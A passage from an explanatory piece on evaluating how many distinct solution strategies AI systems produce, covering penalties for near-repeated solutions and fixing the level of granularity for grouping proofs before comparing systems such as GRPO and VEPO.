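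The original weights also need changing for AI systems, which can produce far more solutions than a student in an exam. A model that repeated the magnet solution 101 times would earn 10 + 100 · 0.1 = 20 points, as much as System 2, so near repeats should earn nothing. Variants cause a similar problem, because a system with one method and ten variants also scores 20. Reporting the numbers of groups and variants separately avoids this confusion.

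### Fixing one level in advance

Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that several groupings of the same proofs may be valid, depending on how finely one reads them. If evaluators choose among those groupings after seeing the results, they can favour one system without changing any labels. Even honest evaluators are more likely to find a difference due to chance if they try many levels of granularity. Fixing one level beforehand prevents both problems and leaves a single main result to test.

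Fu and colleagues fixed their threshold before comparing GRPO with VEPO and did not vary it in their later checks. The gain of 0.37 groups per problem is therefore well supported at the level of granularity they chose, but it might shrink or disappear at a coarser one.

Evaluators who use a language-model judge can set the level of granularity in its instructions, as Lee and colleagues and *Rewarding the Rare* did. They also have to keep the same judge throughout, because another judge may draw finer or coarser distinctions from the same wording.

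The main level of granularity should suit the purpose of the test. Researchers can then report results at other levels as secondary findings, along with any merge that reverses the systems' ranking. Publishing the strategies each system found at the finest level also helps, because readers with a different purpose can merge them and recalculate the rate. They couldn't recover those finer results from the coarse ones alone.
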